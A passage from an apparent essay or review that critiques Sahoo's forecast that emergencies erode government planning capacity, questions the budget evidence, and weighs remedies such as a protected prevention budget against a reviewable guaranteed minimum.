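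Even with correct percentages, one country's budget over 17 years could not establish the mechanism. Congress may have cut prevention for reasons unrelated to emergencies, and AI systems were not allocating the money. A better test would count the long-range planners in many agencies before and after a crisis, and compare the changes with those in agencies that had no crisis. There is also evidence against a simple decline in capacity. Baumgartner and colleagues found that institutions created in a burst of attention often outlast it, so an emergency can increase a government's capacity as well as reduce it.

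Sahoo's suggested remedies are useful even if the forecast is wrong. Sahoo would always require human deliberation for some decisions, so that officials stay in practice, and would give prevention a constitutionally protected budget that only a supermajority could change. This protection would stop ministers from taking money from prevention in every emergency, but it would also let a minority block help for the unemployed in a severe recession, and it could preserve a useless agency for decades. A small guaranteed minimum, which an ordinary majority had to review every five years, would keep a core of planners in place and leave the rest of the budget free for people who had just lost their jobs.
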